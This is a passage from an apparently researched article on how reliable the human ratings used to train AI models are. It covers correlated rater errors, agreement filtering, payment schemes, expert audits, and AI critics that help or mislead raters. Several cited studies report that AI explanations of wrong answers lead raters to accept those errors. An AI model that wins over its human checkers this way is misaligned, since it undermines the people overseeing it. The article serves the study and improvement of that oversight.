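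*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. If something that voters share can make most of them wrong on some items, extra voters can't remove those errors. If it only adds noise, a vote still reaches the truth, but more slowly. The paper also estimates how many independent voters a group of `n` is worth when their votes have a correlation of `γ`:

`effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)`

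With a correlation of 0.1, three raters are worth 2.5 independent ones and a thousand are worth about ten.

Agreement can also rise as accuracy falls. In the table, raters who are fooled 95% of the time agree just as often as raters who are fooled 5% of the time, and kappa doesn't reveal the difference. Suppose the longer answer is true in half of a set of comparisons and appears equally often on each side. Raters who independently pick the true answer 80% of the time have a kappa of 0.36. Raters who pick the longer answer 95% of the time have a kappa of 0.81, although they are right only half the time.

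Dawid and Skene's method can even rate raters who skim above one who checks. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 70% of comparisons. Two raters skim and pick the longer answer 95% of the time, so they are right 68% of the time. A third rater checks and is right 95% of the time. The skimmers agree with each other more than with the checker, so the method treats the longer answer as correct. Given enough items, it would estimate that the skimmers are 95% accurate and the checker is 68% accurate.

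Knowing each rater's real accuracy might not solve this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. Even with the correct error rate for each judge, a method that assumes their errors are independent chooses the wrong label, because it counts the two related votes as separate evidence. *JABER* (2026), a method for data labelled by people and AI models, estimates both whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a bias. An employer would probably still need some judgements from people who had checked the answers to tell correct labels from shared bias.

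### Agreement rates in preference data

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test given to the first, agreed 77.3% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and raters made independent mistakes, 72.6% agreement would be equally consistent with each rater being right 84% of the time or wrong 84% of the time.

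More recent figures vary widely. *TaP* (2025) found that people agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 comparisons, while AI models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The models may have agreed more because they were more consistent or because they shared more mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. The annotators disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of the comparisons, a count that leaves out cases in which everyone chose a tie or a slight preference. The weighted kappa was 0.268.

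Low agreement doesn't prove that raters were careless, because some of this disagreement is about taste, and the same person doesn't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated comparisons after three days preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

### What filtering removes

An employer can raise agreement by improving the work or by discarding labels that disagree. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) did both in *HelpSteer2*. At least three annotators scored each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. The team kept the three closest sets of scores. It also clarified the instructions, and the vendor, Scale AI, reviewed the work and removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped items on which large disagreements remained.

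| Stage | Weighted kappa for helpfulness | Weighted kappa for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 0.465 | 0.472 |
| After clearer instructions, reviews and filtering | 0.706 | 0.715 |
| After dropping items with large disagreements | 0.791 | 0.793 |

About half of the annotations never reached the final dataset. *Diverging Preferences* used individual annotators' scores to work out which answer each preferred, and found a weighted kappa of just 0.389.

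A reward model trained on the filtered data led a public ranking at the time, with 92% accuracy. But that score depends on the whole process and a very large model, so it doesn't show how much the filtering contributed. Scores for correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with scores for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more once most answers are well written. Raters' overall impressions may also have influenced their judgement of the facts, as they seemed to in Hosking and colleagues' study.

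Keeping only the labels that agree most can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always match. An employer who keeps those three will report perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it doesn't disappear.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter on more than 40,000 comparisons and reported a weighted kappa of 0.890. They attribute this to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. They also encouraged annotators to check facts online, but the kappa doesn't show how many did. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared the final labels with the annotations that produced them and found 100% agreement wherever there was a clear preference, though the paper says this isn't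 an independent check.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), a paper from the CoMeDi workshop on disagreement in language data, offers a better test of filtering. In the study, 33 graduate students judged 720 items from Anthropic's feedback data in two formats. In one, they rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of two answers and said how much better it was. Two students judged each item.

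| Result | Rating answers separately | Choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two students gave the same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for scores, all items | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa for scores, after removing large disagreements | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Neither format had a clear advantage, although developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. Raters strongly disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats, with only about a quarter of those items overlapping.

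Removing 10% to 13% of the items made both sets of labels look much more reliable. But when Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's own labels across the two formats, filtering raised kappa only from 0.54 to 0.59. Most of the improvement therefore didn't carry over to another way of asking the same question. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so agreement might have been higher with a clear standard.

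Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change the overall result. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters scored content about 13 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average harm rating as well as make it less noisy.

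They then simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% of prompts may combine the two counts. Some borderline verdicts would also change by chance in such small panels.

Nobody knows which verdicts were right, and a rater who gives every prompt on a theme the maximum score counts as consistent, even if some of the prompts are much less harmful than others. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also found no clear divide between good and bad raters, and personal characteristics were weak predictors of who would be inconsistent.

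### Paying raters to agree

Under peer prediction, raters earn more when their labels match or help to predict other raters' labels. In the simplest version, each rater gets a bonus for matching another rater chosen at random. Checking the AI answers is the best way to earn this bonus if a rater expects the others to check, but not if the rater expects them to skim.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that schemes that reward agreement can encourage raters to judge by features that are easy to see. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but anyone can see its length at a glance. If all the students grade by length, they may agree more often than if they read carefully, and they do less work. Some schemes discount the agreement that students could get by always giving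 the same grade, but this doesn't stop them from grading by length, because length varies between essays.

Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on raters' reports can guarantee that careful work pays best, unless its designer knows in advance how raters' careful judgements will relate to one another. They propose instead that a trusted expert evaluate a random share of the items. Raters earn more for matching the expert on those items and receive fixed pay for the rest. Gold questions work in much the same way.

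In an invented example, checking an item takes effort that a rater values at 50 cents, and matching the expert on a reviewed item earns $10. A rater who checks matches the expert 95% of the time, and one who always picks the longer answer matches 50% of the time. If the other items earn fixed pay, checking breaks even when the expert reviews about 11% of items (0.50 / (10 × 0.45)). If those items instead earn a $1 bonus for matching another rater, and everyone else picks the longer answer, a rater who starts checking loses half of those bonuses. The expert would then have to review 20% of items for checking to break even.

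In every such scheme that Gao and colleagues examined, paying for agreement either increased the expert review needed or left it unchanged. Their proof assumes that rewards cost the designer nothing, as with grades or points. Employers, however, pay in money. If checking costs $7.50, as in the earlier example, the $10 bonus would have to be $150 to break even at 11%.

Paying for agreement has worked in some experiments. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. In the typo trial by Ho and colleagues, workers did better when they could earn a bonus for finding errors that others had found. Those workers had no easy way to match each other without reading the article, whereas raters of AI answers could match each other by choosing the longer answer without checking either one.

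### When raters have to reach a consensus

The Guardian has described how some raters have to meet and settle their disagreements. This can work well for factual questions. If two raters guess the same wrong date for the opening of the Suez Canal, a third who looked it up can show them the source and correct the mistake, whereas a majority vote would have kept the wrong date.

But if nobody brings a source, the most confident or senior person may win the argument. Piece rates also encourage people to give in. A rater who spends ten minutes defending a verdict could have earned about $8 by skimming more items at $2.50 each. The final record then shows full agreement, even if one person still thinks the answer is false. *PairPref* avoids this problem by reporting how often its annotators agreed before they resolved their disagreements.

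Removing people who often disagree could also penalise honest dissent. Suppose one comparison in ten contains a fluent falsehood, and raters who skim prefer the false answer 80% of the time. On those comparisons, as in the earlier audit example, a careful rater agrees with a skimmer 23% of the time, while two skimmers agree 68% of the time. If everyone agrees 80% of the time on the rest, the careful rater's overall agreement is 74%, compared with 79% for a skimmer among other skimmers. A gap that small might not get the careful rater removed. But a rater who knows the employer tracks agreement may go along with the others on the few items where dissent would be most useful.

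### What a second label catches

Double-labelling, like easy gold questions, exposes people who click at random or have misread the instructions. It can also show that the instructions may be unclear, if many raters disagree on the same kind of item. Accidental slips are usually independent, so a vote among raters removes most of them.

Extra labels are more useful for catching fluent falsehoods when disagreements trigger a fact-check than when the labels are counted as votes. If a false answer independently fools each rater 65% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 72% of the time. If the employer instead uses two raters and sends every disagreement to an expert who checks the facts, the answer is accepted only when it fools both raters, which happens 42% of the time.

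This still takes a lot of expert time. Suppose a batch of 1,000 answers contains 100 of these falsehoods, and each rater wrongly rejects 10% of the accurate answers. The two raters would disagree on about 208 answers. The expert would need nearly 42 hours to check them at 12 minutes each, compared with 200 hours for the whole batch. The expert would catch about 46 falsehoods, both raters would reject another 12, and the remaining 42 would get through. The employer could estimate how many it was missing by also having the expert check a random sample of the answers that both raters accepted.

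The employer could also pay for one careful label instead of several quick ones. In the earlier example, a rater took 3 minutes to skim a comparison and 12 minutes to check it. Five raters who skimmed would spend 15 minutes in total. If the false answer fooled each of them 65% of the time, their majority would choose it 76% of the time. One rater who spent 12 minutes checking, with 95% accuracy, would choose it 5% of the time.

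## Tests of asking for evidence and helping raters check

Employers can also change the task so that raters can't easily submit a label without checking, or so that checking takes less time. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on simpler work than comparing two long AI answers.

### Asking for a quotation

One option is to make raters quote the text that supports their label. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) tested this with workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers only chose a label, while others also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Both tasks paid 5 cents an item and covered the same 700 pages.

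Individual labels were right 80% of the time when workers supplied a quotation and 65% when they didn't, even though the researchers ignored the quotations when scoring the labels. Experienced workers took 29 seconds with a quotation and 27 without. In a third version, a reviewer saw the first worker's label and quotation, which took another 26 seconds. Reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced no new ones.

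Kutlu and colleagues suggest that justifying a choice makes people think, and that faking a plausible quotation takes as much effort as doing the job honestly. But the small difference in time applies only to people who completed at least 20 items. Beginners were slower, and some may have given up on the quotation task because it paid no more.

Other trials were less encouraging. In one by Drapeau and colleagues, cited by Kutlu and colleagues, written reasons improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it further. In another, by Chang and colleagues, asking for reasons didn't improve accuracy by itself. Both trials let workers write freely instead of requiring an exact excerpt. However, asking for excerpts doubled the time per item in a study by Zaidan and colleagues.

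Employers can easily misjudge the extra time it takes to mark evidence. For *ERASER* (2019), Mechanical Turk workers marked all the evidence for an answer in a document, which took 21 minutes on average. They earned $1.50, or about $4.29 an hour, a rate the researchers hadn't intended. *ER-Test* (2022) paid 25 cents for a label and 35 cents for a label with a marked explanation. At its promised minimum of $16 an hour, those payments cover 56 and 79 seconds of work. Asking for evidence without raising the piece rate lowers the hourly pay of raters who provide it honestly.

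For AI answers, the quotation would have to come from an outside source, since quoting the answer shows only what it claims. A source that gives 1869 for the opening of the Suez Canal is enough to reject an answer that gives 1859. But it doesn't show that the rest of a competing answer that gives 1869 is true, and a rater in a hurry will probably quote whatever is easiest to confirm.

### Grading claim by claim

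An employer can require raters to judge every claim in an answer, so that they don't approve the whole answer after confirming one fact. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar method in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Raters judged 1,918 single sentences from a Google chatbot's answers, and a sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

Without AI help, the raters were right 75.1% of the time and judged about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, a 20-sentence answer would take 48 minutes. Jain and colleagues had raters judge single sentences because reliable reference labels were easier to collect for them. They didn't compare this method with grading whole answers, so the study doesn't show which catches more errors.

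An employer could save time by asking raters to check only a few claims. If two of an answer's 20 claims are false, a rater who checks three at random has a 28% chance of catching at least one false claim. Raters comparing two answers could do better by starting with the claims on which the answers disagree.

### A paid "cannot verify" label

Some claims take longer to check than the time a rater is given. An employer could pay raters the same for a "cannot verify" label as for any other, then send those items to someone with more time or expertise. Raters could then admit doubt without losing money, whereas a rule against skipping tasks pushes them to guess.

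Studies often discourage raters from saying they are unsure. Jain and colleagues let raters choose "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid it and scored it as wrong. Kutlu and colleagues left out a neutral option so that unsure workers would have to lean one way. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI let contractors decline to review a piece of code. The contractors declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. But they took a median of about 50 minutes per review, so they had less reason to decline than someone with a five-minute limit.

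None of these studies tested paying raters the same for "cannot verify" as for other labels, so the effect on accuracy and time is unknown. The obvious risk is that raters would overuse it, since a rater who earns $2.50 a label and clicks "cannot verify" after 30 seconds would make $300 an hour. To limit this, the employer could ask where the rater looked and have someone else try a sample of the same items. Capping these labels would be simpler, but it would penalise raters who happen to get the hardest questions.

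### Untimed checks by an expert

An employer can also pay an expert to re-check a random sample of labels without a time limit. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong without adding to the ordinary rater's time per item. If the expert spends 12 minutes on each of 100 labels and finds 12 wrong, the audit takes 20 hours and the true error rate is probably between 6% and 20%. Checking 400 labels would take 80 hours and narrow the range to about 9% to 16%.

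Removing the time limit isn't enough to ensure that raters find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of long passages and told them to take as much time as they needed. When the summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, participants found it only 27% of the time. The instructions also told them to read no more of the passage than necessary, which an auditor's instructions shouldn't do.

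A second rater from the same pool may not find much either. In McAleese and colleagues' study of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", a second contractor gave a much lower rating only 6% of the time. When an AI critic had flagged a problem and contractors could read its criticism, they found a serious problem in 24% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had picked out the more doubtful answers and contractors may have believed some bad criticisms, but the gap still suggests that an unaided second reading misses many problems.

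In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes having an AI rate everything and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings where the AI is worse at predicting them. This should make better use of expensive experts, but the subsample needs to include some items on which the AI seems reliable. Jain and colleagues sent people only the 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least sure. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. But their figures imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were in the other 1,638 sentences, which nobody would have checked.

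### The first AI critics

An AI critic reads an answer and lists possible mistakes, which the rater can accept, edit or reject. The hope is that confirming a mistake takes less time than finding it.

In the study by Saunders and colleagues, raters who saw eight AI criticisms of a summary found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided raters. The summary's writer judged 71% of the problems reported by aided raters to be valid, compared with 73% for unaided raters. Because aided raters reported more problems, valid reports rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and false alarms rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. The criticisms saved little time in an earlier trial, where raters took about 6.3 minutes with eight criticisms or none, and 5.8 minutes with four.

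The critic was less useful when raters compared two answers, which is the usual task in RLHF. Raters worked faster with its help, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Criticisms written by people did improve accuracy. However, the researchers scored raters against the combined verdict of five unaided people, who could all have missed the same false but fluent claim.

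McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. They had contractors plant subtle bugs, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than experienced contractors did. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone but raised more false alarms, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

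### Showing sources or showing a verdict

Later studies compared critics that give a verdict with tools that only find evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge claims that were deliberately hard to verify. People who read ChatGPT's explanation were about as accurate as those who read Wikipedia passages (74% and 73%), and they took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help.

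A larger experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. The 162 participants checked short AI answers about science articles, and 30% of the answers were wrong. The last column is estimated from the study's other figures.

| What people could consult | Time per answer | Verdicts that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
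|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 26% |
| Three relevant passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 19% |
| An AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who saw the explanation were clearly worse at catching wrong answers. An employer who looked only at speed and overall accuracy could miss this. But Irons and colleagues had told the AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. A critic that looks for mistakes should mislead people less often.

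Jain and colleagues used an AI that searched the web and tried to reach the right verdict. They tested nine forms of help on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, where its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. The final figure in the table is again an estimate.

| Help shown to raters | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
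| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Every form slowed raters down, probably because it gave them more to read. People in the two other experiments could save time by reading an explanation instead of longer texts, but the raters in this one could also do their own research.

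When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped. The raters' unaided accuracy on the same sentences had risen to 74.1%, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Employers should therefore keep testing whether a critic helps as their raters gain experience.

### When raters defer to the AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant.

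Extra pay doesn't seem to stop raters from following an AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. Overall accuracy didn't clearly improve, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) also found that performance pay made no meaningful difference when people corrected an AI's labels. In that study, annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected.

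Raters can also agree more because they are deferring to the same AI. In a small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers read the same AI critique of a paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have settled a real disagreement, or it may have anchored the four reviewers to the same view. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case where three raters without AI help chose the same answer as the original user, while three with AI help chose the other one. The AI had criticised the user's choice for mentioning a film without context, but neither the AI nor the raters could see the earlier conversation. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the aided raters reasoned badly.

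*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Explanations didn't make people rely too heavily on an AI fact-checker, and users often turned to the evidence to spot misleading explanations. But the group without explanations also saw the AI's verdict, so the study doesn't show what people would have decided without seeing that verdict.

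Raters may also let an AI write their reasons. Saunders and colleagues found that raters edited only 15.3% of the AI criticisms they used. The study allowed raters to use criticisms unedited, and these may be correct, but the finding shows that a written reason can be weak evidence of the rater's own work. The idea that faking a quotation takes as much effort as honest work dates from 2020, but a chatbot can now find a quotation in seconds. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear on the linked page, but it is harder to tell whether the rater has read them in context.

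It might help to ask raters for their own verdict before showing them the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. An employer could also include some false criticisms among its gold questions, to see which raters reject them.

Raters also need time to reject a criticism. People rating critiques for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) needed about 5 to 15 minutes for each short argument and critique. A factual objection with a link to its source should be quicker to settle, but a critic that raises five doubtful objections could take more time than it saves.

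### How to spend 1,000 minutes

Suppose an employer can pay for 1,000 minutes of rating. As in the earlier examples, a comparison takes 3 minutes to skim or 12 to check, and raters pick the true answer 95% of the time when they check and the better-written answer 80% of the time when they skim. Suppose also that 30% of comparisons contain factual claims that matter to the choice, and that the better-written answer is false in a third of those, or 10% of the total.

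| Plan | Comparisons labelled | Comparisons without important factual claims | Fluent falsehoods rejected | Fluent falsehoods preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 333 | 233 | 7 | 27 |
| Check everything | 83 | 58 | 8 | Fewer than 1 |
| Check only comparisons with important factual claims | 175 | 123 | 17 | 1 |

The mixed plan looks best here, but skimming produces more correct labels than checking everything. Skimmers label about 60 of 100 factual comparisons correctly, while raters who check everything label about 24 of 25 correctly. The larger set might train a better reward model if the skimmers' mistakes were random, but here they prefer most of the fluent false answers.

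The mixed plan also depends on sorting the comparisons quickly and correctly. If sorting takes a minute per comparison, the total drops from 175 comparisons to 149. If 80% of comparisons contain important factual claims, the total drops to 98 even if sorting takes no time, which is not many more than if raters checked everything. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) suggests using AI ratings to decide which prompts need more human raters, since people agreed more when the AI clearly preferred one answer. But people and AI can both prefer an answer that is fluent but false, so a strong AI preference is not a good reason to skip a fact-check.

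Checked comparisons would also need a higher piece rate than skimmed ones, or raters would have a reason to skim them all.

To choose between the plans, an employer would need to know how many comparisons depend on facts, how often the better-written answer is false, and how accurate raters are when they skim and when they check. The employer could estimate all of these by having experts audit a random sample with no time limit, while some raters skim the same sample and others check it.

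The employer would also need to know how a reward model responds to fewer but more accurate labels. It could train a separate reward model on each plan's labels, then test them all on comparisons with known answers. That still wouldn't show how the finished chatbots would behave. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test of their critic would be to compare models trained with and without its help, but they found this too expensive.
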